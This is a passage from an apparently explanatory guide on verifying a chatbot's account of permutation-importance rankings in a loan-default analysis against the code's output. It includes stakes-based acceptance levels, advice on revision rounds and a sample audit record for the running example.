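| High | A lending policy, a medical decision or a publication | The order holds across refits, an independent implementation agrees, a specialist has reviewed the data and the interpretation, and no unresolved difference could change the decision |

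The rule tests for clear contradictions rather than setting a minimum agreement score, because the lender may act on the one pair that is reversed. The running example fails at the medium level because it ranks savings above the loan amount. Its claim that the checking account is the strongest predictor also needs to change to "one of the two strongest".

When the stakes are low, the user can ignore the chatbot's ranking and read the code's output instead. When the stakes are higher, the user can send the chatbot a list of its errors and recheck the whole explanation after each revision, because a revision can introduce new errors. When He and Martens allowed ten rounds of revision, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two. If the explanation still has errors after two revisions, it is quicker to replace the ranking with text that a program generates from the output.

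If the account includes a reason that can't be confirmed from the output, the user can look for evidence, label the reason as a possible explanation, or delete it. When the stakes are high, an unsupported reason should be deleted, because readers may remember it better than the scores.

### A record to keep with the analysis

A short record lets someone else repeat the check. Fu and colleagues' system keeps one for each finding, with the computed result, what could make the interpretation too broad, what the chart showed and the final wording. The record also shows whether the system chose to retain, qualify or reconsider the interpretation. The same three choices can be applied to a ranking. A record for the running example might look like this, with invented details about the run.

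| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Data and code | The loan table and its row count, the saved program, and the library versions |
| Output | The printed table of five scores with their standard deviations |
| Seed | 17, set before the run |
| Importance measure | Permutation importance: loss in AUC on held-out loans, averaged over ten shuffles |
| Extracted claims | Checking account first (0.058), duration second, savings third, amount fourth, age fifth; longer loans raise the risk; more savings lower it |
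| Decisions | Retain age in last place; qualify the checking account's first place; reconsider savings above amount |
| Final wording | Duration and checking account matter most and are too close to rank; amount is third, savings fourth and age fifth |
| Unresolved differences | Whether duration or the checking account ranks first across refits; whether longer loans and smaller savings go with more defaults in this table |

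If anyone edits the final wording later, they should extract its claims again and update the record.
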